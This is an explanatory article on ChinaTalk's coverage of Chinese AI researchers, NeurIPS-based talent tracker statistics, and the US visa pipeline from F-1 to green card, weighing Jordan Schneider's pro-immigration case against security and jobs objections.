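# ChinaTalk on Chinese AI Talent, Universities and US Immigration Policy

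## What is ChinaTalk, and how has it covered AI talent?

ChinaTalk is an American newsletter and podcast about China, technology and US policy. Jordan Schneider founded and edits it, with a staff of four. ChinaTalk calls itself "a hybrid think tank and media outlet". The staff publish research on subjects such as chips and Chinese AI companies, and Schneider interviews analysts, policymakers and academics for the podcast. He previously worked at Rhodium Group, a research firm, and Bridgewater, a hedge fund, and he has a master's degree in economics from Peking University's Yenching Academy.

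Schneider often writes about the people who do advanced AI research, where they trained, and whether the United States lets them stay. Many of them come from China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that in studies of top AI papers, authors originally from China contribute at least as much to American output as authors from the United States do. Schneider has argued since 2020 that the United States harms itself when it makes life difficult for these researchers.

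His audience is fairly large for such a specialized subject. The newsletter had just passed 75,000 subscribers on Substack when it published *The 20 Most Interesting Ideas We've Found in 2026* in July 2026. ChinaTalk also says that thousands of senior officials and business leaders read it and that half of the podcast's listeners are outside the United States, but those claims come from a pitch to advertisers and may be somewhat inflated. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, has also distributed the podcast, without editorial control over it.

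ChinaTalk's past grants came from Coefficient Giving (a philanthropic funder), Emergent Ventures and the AI company Anthropic, among others. Anthropic hires from the pool of researchers whose visas are in dispute, so it has a stake in immigration policy. The grant doesn't prove that Anthropic influenced ChinaTalk's coverage, and ChinaTalk has published unflattering things about the company. For example, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek who especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

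### Whose opinion is it?

ChinaTalk publishes essays, interviews, travel reports and annotated translations of Chinese material. People tend to cite all of these as "ChinaTalk says", which is wrong for much of the output.

The best evidence of Schneider's position is what he writes under his own name. On talent, this is mostly a July 2020 essay and an April 2025 newspaper op-ed he wrote with Angela Shen, then ChinaTalk's robotics and biotech analyst. A staff writer's essay is weaker evidence of Schneider's view, though he presumably thought it worth publishing.

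The opinions in an interview are the guest's, but Schneider's choice of guests is some evidence of what he thinks. Divyansh Kaushik, a computer scientist turned policy adviser, has appeared at least three times to discuss visas or research funding, and Schneider probably wouldn't keep inviting him if he found him unpersuasive. The invitations don't show that Schneider endorses any particular proposal.

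Translations are the weakest evidence, and the easiest to misattribute. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, from late 2024, is an annotated translation of an interview with Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive. An outlet belonging to 36Kr, a Chinese media company, had published the original that July. At least four people's views sit on the one page:

- The Chinese journalist admires Liang and presents him as a technological idealist.
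- Liang describes his own company, including his claim that nobody on the team behind one of its models had come back from overseas.
- ChinaTalk's introduction adds a judgment of its own, that Liang uses young domestic talent "far better" than labs that spent heavily on returnees (Chinese researchers who studied or worked abroad and then moved back).
- A bracketed note marked "Jordan" interrupts one of Liang's answers. In it Schneider argues that a sharp person in their twenties can push AI algorithms forward without a PhD or years in industry, which he thinks is much less true of chipmaking.

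Only the introduction and the bracketed note count as ChinaTalk's position. Liang's remark about his team may well be accurate, but it comes from an executive with a company to promote, and ChinaTalk's decision to translate it doesn't make it more reliable.

Attribution is sometimes more complicated. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) translates a panel of Chinese policy experts. Bit Wise is an anonymous contributor's pen name, and the piece was published under a staff member's byline. Summaries can also obscure who said what. ChinaTalk's July 2026 list of ideas has an entry on how pessimistic China's AI leaders are about catching up. That generalization is ChinaTalk's, but the supporting estimate, a chance of about 20% that the leading model in three to five years will be Chinese, came from one speaker on a translated panel, the former technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen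 models.

### From a Chinese university to a US lab

Most of the US debate over Chinese AI talent is about one career path. A student earns a bachelor's degree in China, does a doctorate in the United States, joins a US company or university, and eventually becomes a permanent resident. The student needs separate permission from the US government for each stage after the bachelor's degree.

The doctorate requires an F-1, the main US student visa. Applicants have to persuade a consular officer that they intend to go home afterwards, which is awkward for those who hope to work in the US. In the July 2020 ChinaTalk essay *How Bad US Immigration Policy Helps China Get Ahead*, Schneider wrote that four in five computer science graduate students in America held an F-1.

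The US government can refuse a foreign student's visa or revoke it during their studies, and recent administrations have given students reason to worry about both. In July 2020 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) told foreign students that they could not remain in the country if their universities had moved all teaching online. The USC US-China Institute's *US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, Policy on International Students* (2020) reproduces the order, which ICE withdrew eight days later. ChinaTalk's *How to Lose a Tech War* counts roughly 1,400 international students and scholars who lost their visas or exchange records within about a month in the spring of 2025, some over dismissed traffic tickets. In late May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a plan to "aggressively revoke visas for Chinese students", including those with Communist Party connections, in a statement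 that The China Week (2025) reprinted. The plan also covered students in sensitive research fields, according to *Trump's Crackdown on Foreign Student Visas Could Derail Critical AI Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Several of ChinaTalk's early guests came from CSET, a policy research group.

Having an F-1 visa revoked is probably the worst possible interruption, because it can end a doctorate before the student has anything to show for it, and every later step depends on finishing the degree.

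Optional Practical Training (OPT) lets international students work on their student visas after they graduate. Most graduates get one year, and those in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) can get two more. Many new PhDs start at a company this way, and their employers can use those years to try repeatedly for a longer-term visa. OPT is based on regulation rather than statute, so an administration can narrow it by rewriting the rules.

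The longer-term visa is usually the H-1B, the main temporary work visa for skilled workers. The employer applies for it. Congress caps the number of new ones, at 85,000 a year, and when applications exceed the cap a draw decides who gets one. Universities and nonprofit research institutes are exempt, so a researcher who wants to be a professor can skip the draw, while one who wants to join a commercial AI lab generally can't. (The very strongest candidates have another option, the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability, which has no cap.)

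Indians make up over 70% of the people approved for H-1B visas and Chinese workers about 11%, according to the German broadcaster DW. American fights over the program are therefore mostly about Indian engineers. They also affect Chinese AI researchers, who are rarely the main target.

Presidents can do a lot here without Congress. In June 2020 Donald Trump suspended the entry of new H-1B workers, and in September 2025 he introduced a $100,000 fee. In *Trump's $100,000 H-1B fee could choke off startups' access to AI talent*, Nolan (2025) expected the fee to hurt startups more than big technology companies. That October, US Citizenship and Immigration Services issued guidance exempting people already in the country who were changing status. The fee therefore didn't normally apply to the path described here, in which a graduate moves from a student visa to an H-1B, but a startup hiring someone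 directly from Beijing still had to pay it.

The last step is the green card, which gives permanent residence. An employer usually sponsors it, although some researchers qualify on their own record. Congress limits the share that can go to people born in any one country, so applicants born in China or India often wait for years. During the wait they typically stay on the H-1B, and losing a job can mean having to leave the US. For strong AI researchers, the main obstacle at this stage is delay rather than rejection, and their status can remain unsettled well into their thirties.

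Later steps also affect earlier ones. An eighteen-year-old or a new graduate deciding where to study will consider whether they can get a job there afterward. Schneider's 2020 essay quotes the academic Bill Kerr on a natural experiment. Before 2004, on Kerr's account, foreign students could count on an H-1B at graduation. Then the cap fell back to 65,000, but special agreements protected students from five countries, which gave researchers a comparison group. Undergraduate enrollment from the affected countries dropped by 14%, and their applicants' average SAT score fell by 20 points. So a change to a work visa altered who applied to college, years before any of them would have needed the visa. It is less clear how far this applies to AI doctorates. Someone with an offer from a top lab is more likely than the average undergraduate to get a visa somehow, but also has more invitations from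 other countries.

Despite all this, most Chinese AI researchers who earn American PhDs have stayed in the country to work. Schneider put the share at around 90% in 2020. For Chinese science and engineering doctorates more broadly, *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from SCCEI, a Stanford center on China's economy, reports that over 90% of those who graduated in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later, and that roughly 83% of more recent graduates were still there as of 2023. These figures cover only people who came and finished their degrees, so they leave out anyone who looked at the visa rules and chose, for example, Toronto instead.

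### Six years of coverage

ChinaTalk started on the subject in early 2020, before the pandemic had reached the visa system. Schneider, in *AI Basic Research in China and the U.S*, recorded that February, talked to CSET's Zach Arnold and Ashwin Acharya about Chinese public spending on AI research and how to strengthen the American AI workforce. In June, after Trump's H-1B order, two more CSET researchers, Tina Huang and Remco Zwetsloot, came on for ChinaTalk's *The H1B Ban and National Security* (2020). They discussed the order's lasting effects, other countries' immigration systems, China's efforts to train its own people, and corporate espionage. (ChinaTalk's summary had Trump banning "valid H1B holders", which overstated it. The order exempted people who already held a valid visa.)

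Schneider's essay followed within two weeks, prompted by the ICE rule on online teaching. He used CSET research in it and thanked Zwetsloot for comments, so the essay and the CSET episodes should count as closer to one line of evidence than two. He argued for immigration as a way to compete with China, though he said he found it "profoundly sad" that this seemed to be the only argument for immigration that gained any support.

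Over the next few years ChinaTalk also covered China's domestic talent shortages and the Communist Party thinkers who see America's open immigration policy as a threat to China's technological rise. In 2023 Kaushik, who had just finished a PhD at Carnegie Mellon and worked on the CHIPS and Science Act negotiations, explained to ChinaTalk how complicated the visa system is and why thousands of green cards go unused.

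The DeepSeek translation of late 2024 raised the question of whether a leading Chinese lab needs returnees at all. Coverage soon returned to visas, after Trump's Silicon Valley allies and the immigration restrictionists among his supporters fell out over the H-1B at Christmas. In January 2025, ChinaTalk had Kaushik back to discuss whether high-skill immigration reform could survive the dispute. When DeepSeek suddenly became famous that winter, ChinaTalk interviewed the investor Kevin Xu. The interview, *DeepSeek*, dealt partly with how the company manages its researchers.

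In their April 2025 Washington Post op-ed, Shen and Schneider argued that the crackdown on student visas was giving China an advantage. When Schneider reran it in the newsletter, he added that the two effects of Trump's policies he most feared would be irreversible were the damage to US alliances and to the country's appeal to top foreign talent. Later that spring, he interviewed Kaushik and Alex Rubin, a former CIA China analyst, about cuts to American research funding, which also affect talent because doctoral students need funded places as well as visas.

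Visas are much harder to find in the later coverage. From mid-December 2025 to mid-March 2026, no ChinaTalk headline mentions them, the $100,000 fee or returnees, though episodes may cover subjects their headlines omit. The 2026 pieces that discuss talent look at it from inside Chinese companies. The July list of ideas blamed DeepSeek's status as a national champion for a loss of staff. A month later, ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* went through leaked minutes of a meeting at which Liang told investors that his researchers rarely work overtime and choose about half of their own projects. He was raising money at the time, so he had an interest in giving a flattering account, and it seems at odds with the reported departures. Irene Zhang's September essay looked at how Chinese researchers see the American labs, through the DeepSeek engineer who distrusts Anthropic. He expects AI to match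 his own specialist skills within a year, and says he keeps working because other companies would build it anyway.

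## Where are leading AI researchers educated, and where do they work?

More top-tier AI researchers take their first degree in China than in any other country, and by 2025 more of them worked there too. In the latest count, 57% took their first degree in China and 13% in the United States. About 41% worked in China and 34% in the US. As recently as 2022, many more of them worked in the US than in China.

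These figures come from the author lists of a single annual conference, NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), which many researchers consider the best in the field. MacroPolo, a think tank that the Paulson Institute in Chicago ran for eight years, started with a small study of the 2018 conference, *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019). It then covered the 2019 conference in *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) and the 2022 one in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). MacroPolo closed in 2025. Damien Ma, who had been its managing director, now works at Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment. He and Binyi Yang published a third edition there in September 2026, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*

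(There is another "Version 3.0" online, under the title *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, on a site that carries MacroPolo's archive. It is best ignored. The closure notice on MacroPolo's *The Talent* ruled out any new work there, and the rival page's figure for how many Chinese researchers were still in China in 2019 is less than half the one MacroPolo published at the time.)

### How the trackers count

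The method is to count where researchers with accepted papers earned their first degrees, went to graduate school and work now.

MacroPolo called these authors roughly the top 20% of AI researchers because NeurIPS accepted 21.6% of submitted papers in 2019 and 25.6% in 2022. But the acceptance rate for papers is little guide to what percentage of the world's researchers could get one accepted. A doctoral student who is fifth author on one paper also counts as much as the professor who runs the lab. "Top-tier" is a reasonable label for the group as long as readers don't take the 20% literally.

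The elite tier is much smaller. MacroPolo drew it from the papers the conference selected for talks, around 1% or 2% of submissions. (The Carnegie Endowment uses "elite" for everyone with an accepted paper, so its headlines are about the top tier.) The choice of tier can change the answer a lot. MacroPolo estimated that a quarter of the ordinary authors at the 2018 conference were Chinese-born, compared with only 10 of the 113 in the elite tier. All ten worked at American institutions or were about to. In 2022, far more of the elite tier still worked in the US than in any other country. China's 2025 lead is in the top tier and may not hold in the elite tier.

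Origin means the country of a researcher's first degree, because CVs nearly always give a university but rarely a birthplace or citizenship, and most people go to university in the country where they grew up. Fei-Fei Li, who created the ImageNet dataset, is an exception. She grew up in Sichuan but went to Princeton, so a tracker would count her as American. This definition can mislead readers interested in visas, since a Chinese citizen with a bachelor's degree from Michigan needs a visa as much as one with a degree from Tsinghua. A Tsinghua graduate who became a US citizen fifteen years ago is also still counted as "Chinese-origin".

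MacroPolo's figures for where researchers work depend on how it defines "works in." In its early studies it assigned institutions to the country of their headquarters, so a researcher at Microsoft's lab in Beijing counted as being at an American institution. Kaiming He, who had studied in Beijing and Hong Kong, was living in Beijing and working at that lab when he and his colleagues wrote the paper on deep residual networks (ResNet), a design that nearly all large AI models now borrow from. Under the headquarters rule, his work was American. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Washington Post article by Ma, cites a count by Nature that ranks the ResNet paper as the most-cited research of this century. MacroPolo also included current graduate students, so a doctoral student at Stanford counts as working in the US.

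The samples have grown much larger. For the 2018 conference, MacroPolo looked up 69 authors with Chinese surnames. It estimated that 78% of Chinese researchers who went to graduate school in the US stayed there afterward, based on 14 people, 11 of whom had stayed. The 2019 edition used 675 authors, a sample that the Carnegie Endowment revisited in 2025 to see who had left the US. The 2025 edition covers 10,280 of the 25,677 authors on 5,823 papers.

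Those 10,280 are not a random sample. Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the data come from OpenReview, the website through which researchers submit papers to NeurIPS. Authors enter their own career histories there, and Ma and Yang could only use those that were complete. They processed the histories with AI coding tools, and people checked the results. If researchers in China fill in their profiles more carefully than Americans do, or less carefully, the country shares will be biased, and a bigger sample wouldn't fix that.

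### What the counts found

MacroPolo found that in 2019 nearly 60% of top-tier AI researchers were at American institutions and 10.6% were at Chinese ones. More had already earned their first degrees in China than in any other country, 29% compared with 20% in the US. But 56% of these graduates of Chinese universities were in the US, and only 34% were in China.

By 2022, China's share of leading AI researchers' first degrees had jumped to 47%. The share of researchers working in the US had dropped to 42%, while China's had risen to 28%. At American institutions, 38% of the researchers were of Chinese origin and 37% were of American origin, which is effectively a tie because the figures come from a sample. In 2019, Americans had led 31% to 27%. KrASIA, an Asian technology news site, was among the outlets that repeated the 38% figure.

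ChinaTalk has drawn on this research. Econlib, an economics blog, discussed the 2019 figures after finding them through a post by Schneider and Irene Zhang. The 2025 visa op-ed that ChinaTalk republished relies more on broader statistics, such as an estimate that immigrants co-founded 60% of the top US AI companies. The trackers are better evidence of who does the research.

By 2025, more top-tier AI researchers worked in China than in the US. China's share rose from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6%, while the US share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. Peking University and Tsinghua University took the first two places among institutions ranked by number of authors, followed by KAIST in South Korea and Shanghai Jiao Tong. Google fell from first in 2022 to seventh. Five of the top ten were Chinese universities, up from two.

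The Economist also analysed the 2025 conference and got a slightly lower figure for China. It found that half the researchers had begun their careers there, up from 29% in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. Because the two groups counted separately, their figures of 51% and 57% are decent evidence that the true figure is somewhere near that range.

There is no sign that the number of top-tier researchers in the US shrank, so the change in workplaces was not an exodus from America. NeurIPS accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If the number of authors per paper stayed about the same, the number of top-tier researchers in the US grew by roughly 60%, while the number in China more than tripled. Some of that growth reflects the larger size of the conference.

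The US also remains the largest net importer of researchers. 헤럴드경제's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), a Korean newspaper's report on the study, says that 2,300 people in the sample with first degrees from elsewhere were working in the US, while 155 with American first degrees were working abroad. For China the numbers were 118 in and 1,847 out. These figures compare where people first studied with where they work now, so they don't show how many moved in 2025. About 97% of the top-tier researchers working in China took their first degree there, against about 35% for the US. Nearly a third of the researchers China trains now work abroad, but it still has the most because it trains so many.

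| Top-tier researchers | 2019, MacroPolo | 2022, MacroPolo | 2022, Carnegie Endowment | 2025, Carnegie Endowment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | 46% | 57% |
| First degree from the US | 20% | 18% | 20% | 13% |
| Work in China | 11% | 28% | 27% | 41% |
| Work in the US | 59% | 42% | 46% | 34% |
| Of those in the US, share who are Chinese-origin | 27% | 38% | about 32% | about 36% |
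| Of Chinese-origin researchers, share in the US | 56% | about 34% | 32% | 21% |

The table has two columns for 2022 because the two organizations' figures for that year disagree. The gap is small for most rows, but it is six percentage points for the Chinese-origin share of researchers in the US. Ma and Yang most likely recounted 2022 with a new sample. According to the Korean report, Ma and Yang's 2022 data include 1,460 Chinese-origin researchers. If those are 46.3% of the total, the data cover about 3,150 people. The Carnegie Endowment describes the previous edition's sample as random and much smaller than the new one. Differences in how each team treated students or overseas branches of American companies could also have contributed to the gap.

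The 2025 figures are therefore best compared with the Carnegie column for 2022. On that comparison, American reliance on Chinese-origin researchers rose by four points, to 36%. Using MacroPolo's 38% for 2022 instead would wrongly suggest that it fell.

### Two claims that sound alike

On MacroPolo's figures, 38% of top-tier AI researchers in the US in 2022 were Chinese. People often confuse this with the share of top-tier Chinese researchers who were in the US, which was not 38% and can be calculated from three numbers for the same tier and year.

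Imagine 1,000 top-tier researchers in 2022. Of these, 47% are Chinese-origin, which is 470 people. Separately, 42% work in the US, which is 420 people. Of those 420, 38% are Chinese-origin, or about 160. So 160 of the 470 Chinese-origin researchers work in the US:

(0.38 × 0.42) ÷ 0.47 = 0.34

The answer is 34%. Both statements are about the same 160 people, but one gives them as a share of everyone in the US and the other as a share of everyone from China. The same calculation for 2019 gives 55%, close to MacroPolo's direct count of 56%, so the method is about as accurate as rounded figures allow.

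In 2022 the mistake would have been only four percentage points, because the two groups were of similar size, but it would be much larger now. In the 2025 sample, 21.2% of the 5,903 Chinese-origin researchers, or about 1,250 people, were in the US. They made up about 36% of the 3,514 researchers there, again just ahead of those with American first degrees. A writer could accurately cite the 36% to show that America depends on China, or the 21% to show that China keeps its talent. The Chinese-origin group has grown so fast that a smaller fraction of it now makes up a larger share of the researchers in the US.

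### Tsinghua, Peking and the Yao Class

China's lead in first degrees is partly due to its size. It awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the US, according to 凤凰网. The government has also promoted AI as a subject. WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S* reports more than 2,000 new undergraduate AI programs since 2018, over 300 of them at the most elite universities.

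A few universities account for a disproportionate number of leading AI researchers. In 2019, far more top-tier researchers had been undergraduates at Tsinghua than at any other university in the world. In The Economist's 2025 data, Tsinghua supplied 4% of all NeurIPS authors, while MIT, the leading American university, supplied 1%. Nine of the ten universities that supplied the most authors were Chinese.

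Tsinghua and Peking University, both in northwest Beijing, get first pick of China's students. About 13 million people take the national entrance exam, the gaokao, each year, and each university admits a few thousand of the highest scorers. The best performers in national science competitions can skip the exam. Kaiming He got into Tsinghua this way after winning a first prize in the national physics olympiad.

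Tsinghua then selects again for a special undergraduate program known as the Yao Class, which takes a few dozen students a year. Andrew Yao, a theoretical computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2000, left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004 and started the program in 2005. He wanted to train undergraduates as well as the best American departments do. Some students come straight from the mathematics, physics and informatics olympiads or from the very top of the gaokao rankings, and others apply after arriving at Tsinghua and take further tests.

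Yao Class students spend their first two years on mathematics and the foundations of computer science, at a pace that would be unreasonable for most undergraduates. In the last two they take specialized courses and do research, often spending time at a foreign university or a company lab. By graduation the strongest have published papers, which matter most for admission to American doctoral programs. Many then left for the US. Danqi Chen, for example, earned a doctorate at Stanford and became a professor at Princeton. Others, including the three founders of the facial recognition firm Megvii, stayed in China and started companies. In 2019 Yao added a sister class devoted to AI.

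Peking University has similar programs. John Hopcroft, a Turing Award winner from Cornell, helped with its Turing Class, which began in 2017. Zhu Songchun, who left a professorship at UCLA in 2020, later set up another class at Peking University for students interested in general AI.

The special classes probably deserve less credit than they get. Their students were among China's best young mathematicians before they enrolled, and many would have done well anywhere. The Yao Class is also too small to explain Tsinghua's position. If The Economist's 4% applies to all 25,677 authors, about 1,000 of them started at Tsinghua. The Yao Class has produced only about that many graduates in its history, and some of them went into finance, so most of the 1,000 must have come through ordinary departments. The special classes do add early research experience and a direct route to good supervisors.

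Until recently those supervisors were mostly American. Peking and Tsinghua now lead the ranking of workplaces, which suggests that many students stay for their doctorates, since graduate students write a large share of conference papers. Their staying also gives Chinese companies a supply of researchers who have never needed a visa, and DeepSeek hires many of them.

### Researchers who don't publish

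Conference data underrepresent leading AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic publish much less of their core research than a university lab does because it is commercially valuable. An engineer who spends three years making a model train reliably may never appear on a NeurIPS paper. Since the most secretive companies are American, the counts probably understate the US share of the talent important for building models. The Carnegie Endowment describes American labs as releasing the most advanced models and Chinese labs as following. MacroPolo acknowledged the problem from the start and recommended adding citation counts, other conferences and machine learning contests.

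Little information is available about researchers at closed labs. One source is Mark Zuckerberg's June 2025 memo announcing Meta's Superintelligence Lab, which listed 11 new hires, mostly from OpenAI and Google. All 11 were immigrants, and seven were born in China. Those seven earned their first degrees in China: four at Tsinghua, including Huiwen Chang of the Yao Class, and one each at Peking University, Zhejiang University and the University of Science and Technology of China. They then went to American graduate schools, the career path at issue in the visa debate.

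The eleven people Zuckerberg chose to name are a tiny sample. Meta had recruited these star researchers at great expense, so they aren't representative of its AI staff, let alone the industry. According to a leaked list of the lab's initial team, 50% were from China.

The best counterexample is OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. The Economist found that 15% of its contributors had at least one degree from a Chinese university. That is less than half the 36% among top-tier researchers in the US, even though a Chinese master's degree was enough to be counted. This may be partly because a product's contributor list includes many people who aren't researchers. Still, applying the conference share to an American AI company could easily give an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two.

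## What does ChinaTalk want US immigration policy to do, and does its case hold?

Jordan Schneider wants the US government to stop revoking student visas without good reason and to let more foreign scientists study and settle in the country. His case is strong for AI doctoral students, most of whom are foreign. It is weaker on China, because most of his statistics cover immigrants from all countries and he gives little evidence that the people America deters end up working for China.

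Schneider makes the case most fully in *Trump's Crackdown on Foreign Students Is a Gift to China* (2025), a Washington Post op-ed he wrote with Angela Shen, which ChinaTalk reprinted as *How to Lose a Tech War*. It has few specific proposals. Shen and Schneider want the US to "open the doors to talent" and fund basic science on a large scale, and they remind Trump that he once suggested automatic green cards for foreign graduates of American schools. They don't say which visa rule they would change first.

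### The op-ed's argument

Shen and Schneider begin by saying that international students make up about 42% of STEM PhD graduates in the US. The share is higher in AI. In ChinaTalk's *America’s R&D Reckoning*, recorded about ten days after the op-ed appeared, Divyansh Kaushik put it at 60% for computer science and AI PhDs.

ChinaTalk also says that about 75% of these graduates stay in the US, and about 90% of the Chinese ones. These rates probably come from CSET research on people who finished their doctorates between 2000 and 2015, so they mostly describe decisions people made before Trump first took office.

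They add that foreign students subsidize Americans by paying full tuition. Many undergraduates and master's students do, but AI doctoral students, who matter most for AI research, generally pay no tuition and receive a stipend, often from a federal research grant.

The figure for innovation, 36%, comes from a National Bureau of Economic Research study by Shai Bernstein, Rebecca Diamond and colleagues. They found that immigrants were 16% of inventors and produced about 23% of innovation, measured by patents. The share rises to 36% after adding immigrants' effect on their American-born collaborators, which the researchers estimated from how people's output changed when a co-inventor died early. But the study covers inventors of every nationality in every field. Patents are also a poor measure of AI labs' work, because the labs tend to publish their results or keep them secret.

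The op-ed's only figure about AI is that immigrants co-founded 60% of the top US AI companies, and most of those founders arrived on student visas. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) traces the 60% to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which took the American companies on Forbes's "AI 50" list of promising startups and counted those with at least one immigrant co-founder from any country.

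The 60% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a startup counts even if only one of its founders is an immigrant. Suppose a typical startup has three founders who teamed up at random. Immigrants are about 14% of the US population, so if they were also 14% of founders, about 36% of startups would have an immigrant founder. For that share to reach 60%, immigrants would have to be about 26% of founders, which is nearly twice their share of the population but well short of a majority.

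Shen and Schneider also mention that half of the advanced STEM graduates working in the defense industry were born abroad. Many defense jobs require US citizenship, so the figure reflects people who immigrated long ago more than it reflects today's students.

Kaushik's numbers support the op-ed better than most of its own. He said China has four times the US population and produces twice as many STEM PhDs, so the US produces twice as many per person. But about half of the graduates of US programs are foreign, and without them the two countries would produce roughly the same number per person. Kaushik concluded that global recruitment is America's only viable way to compete.

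Shen and Schneider also argue that the revocations will deter students, because families will look elsewhere if a dismissed traffic ticket can end a doctorate. This is plausible. Foreign undergraduate enrollment dropped after the H-1B cap fell in 2004, which suggests that students do respond to visa rules. But there was very little data on the 2025 revocations when Shen and Schneider wrote. Kaushik cited an 11% fall in international enrollment between March 2024 and March 2025, but the mass revocations began around the end of that period, so they can't explain much of the fall. By November, Kraus was reporting that early government data showed a milder drop than some observers had predicted.

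The op-ed offers the weakest support for its last step, the claim that China gains. A Chinese student who gives up on the US might stay in China or go to Zurich, and an Indian student is very unlikely to choose Beijing. Shen and Schneider cite Xi Jinping's 2021 speech about winning the competition for "human capital" and China's dozens of recruitment programs. These show that Beijing wants the researchers, but not whether it is getting them.

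### What ChinaTalk's guests added

The guests have been more specific about visas. In 2023, Kaushik discussed unused green cards with ChinaTalk. Some are lost because officials don't process enough applications before the fiscal year ends, and the usual remedy is for Congress to "recapture" them. That could shorten the wait for researchers born in China, and politicians could vote for it without raising the annual limit.

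His January 2025 interview with ChinaTalk was partly about whether "creative political maneuvering" could get any such reform through. The fight among Trump's supporters at Christmas 2024 had started over green cards. According to New Lines Magazine, the activist Laura Loomer attacked Sriram Krishnan, a new White House appointee, partly because he had supported removing the per-country limits on green cards. Those limits keep many Chinese researchers waiting. The Lever reports that Steve Bannon sided with Loomer, while Elon Musk and other technology executives defended the H-1B visa.

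Public opinion ought to help the reformers. Kraus cites a 2024 Pew poll in which 71% of Trump supporters favored admitting more high-skilled immigrants. But the opponents seem to care more about the issue. That winter, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said nobody on his AI team would work on immigration policy.

Tina Huang and Remco Zwetsloot, the CSET researchers who came on ChinaTalk in June 2020, had both worked on a report about keeping foreign AI graduates in the United States. CSET lists corporate espionage among the topics they discussed, so Schneider was talking about the security problem with supporters of immigration five years before the op-ed, which doesn't mention spying.

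Schneider has also tried lobbying. In *Dylan, Doug, Jon on AI Mandate of Heaven + Ezra Beef* (2025), he describes trying to save the National Science Foundation and immigrant visas with a letter from AI researchers. They were a sensible group to ask, since 69% of AI researchers in the US called visa and immigration problems a serious obstacle to high-quality research in a 2021 survey that Kraus cites. The rules for foreign students still got stricter in 2026.

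### The case for keeping people out

Jim Risch, the Republican chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, regards Chinese students as a channel for technology transfer. *US to ‘Aggressively Revoke’ Visas Held by Chinese Students* (Ambrose, 2025) quotes him calling each of them "an agent of the Chinese Communist Party", willing or not. Risch expects the Chinese government to debrief students who go home and to threaten the families of those who don't.

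Maria Zuber, an MIT professor who co-chaired a research security roundtable that Congress created, disagrees. She accepts that Beijing could target a student's family, but she knows of no evidence that the US has lost any significant scientific information this way. MIT turns away postdocs from the seven Chinese universities with the closest military ties. Zuber considers that limit sensible but sees no basis for a broad one.

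Zuber is probably right about universities, where most AI research ends up in public papers, but companies have more to steal. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer at Google, with taking confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers while secretly working with Chinese firms. His case supports Risch's side better than any student's does. Kraus would respond to such cases with tighter cybersecurity and better vetting at AI companies, which would also protect against theft by Americans. And if the worry is that graduates will be debriefed when they return to China, the US should want them to stay.

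Another objection is that the US is training a rival's workforce. Senator Tom Cotton argued in 2020 that America was educating China's brightest people to go home and compete with the US, and that they should come to study Shakespeare rather than AI. In June 2026, he and Senator Mike Lee urged the Energy Department to block Chinese citizens from its national laboratories, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2026).

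In *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, published in The Stanford Review, two Stanford students accept Cotton's premise but reject his conclusion. They write that many of China's leading AI researchers earned PhDs at Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon and took the "tacit art of doing research" back to China. They blame the F-1 visa for making students promise to leave, and think every researcher who goes home helps build the next DeepSeek.

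They overstate the effect of the F-1 visa, since most Chinese graduates stay despite it. But their conclusion is right if several graduates stay for each one who leaves, unless those who leave are far more valuable. Cotton's policy would also have hurt China more twenty years ago, because students America refused had few good places to learn AI research at home, whereas now they can go to Tsinghua.

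The third complaint is about American jobs. In *Policy primer*, Milliken (2025) notes that Trump justified the $100,000 H-1B fee by accusing employers of hiring foreigners instead of Americans to keep salaries down. Vivek Ramaswamy, an entrepreneur and Trump ally, favors skilled immigration but has called the H-1B "indentured servitude" that benefits only the sponsoring company, according to Fortune (2024).

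The displacement objection is weak for leading AI researchers, because companies that offer some of them nine-figure pay packages aren't trying to save on wages. It is stronger for ordinary programming jobs, where a new American graduate may well lose out to a foreign one. Kraus concedes a trade-off between leading in AI and reserving AI jobs for Americans, and adds that companies may respond to restrictions by hiring abroad. Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026) reports that changes to the visa process have already affected hiring plans and that Alphabet, Google's parent company, is expanding in India. Ramaswamy's complaint is really about workers who can't easily leave their sponsor, and faster green cards would help with that.

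### What the government has done

Since the op-ed, the administration has mostly done the opposite of what ChinaTalk recommends. Its best-known measure, the $100,000 fee, spared most Chinese AI graduates already in the US, but several lesser-known measures do affect them.

| Measure | Status in autumn 2026 | Effect on Chinese AI graduates and students already in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking Chinese students' visas | Rubio announced it in May 2025; Trump appeared to reverse it in June | Could have ended a degree midway |
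| $100,000 H-1B fee | Courts have blocked it | None for those who changed status inside the country |
| Weighted H-1B draw | In force | Better odds for the highly paid, worse for many others |
| $103,265 H-1B fee | Proposed | Companies would pay it to hire them; universities wouldn't |
| $100,000 fee on OPT | Under consideration in August | Could block a first job after graduation |
| Four-year limit on student stays | Final rule | Most doctoral students would need an extension |
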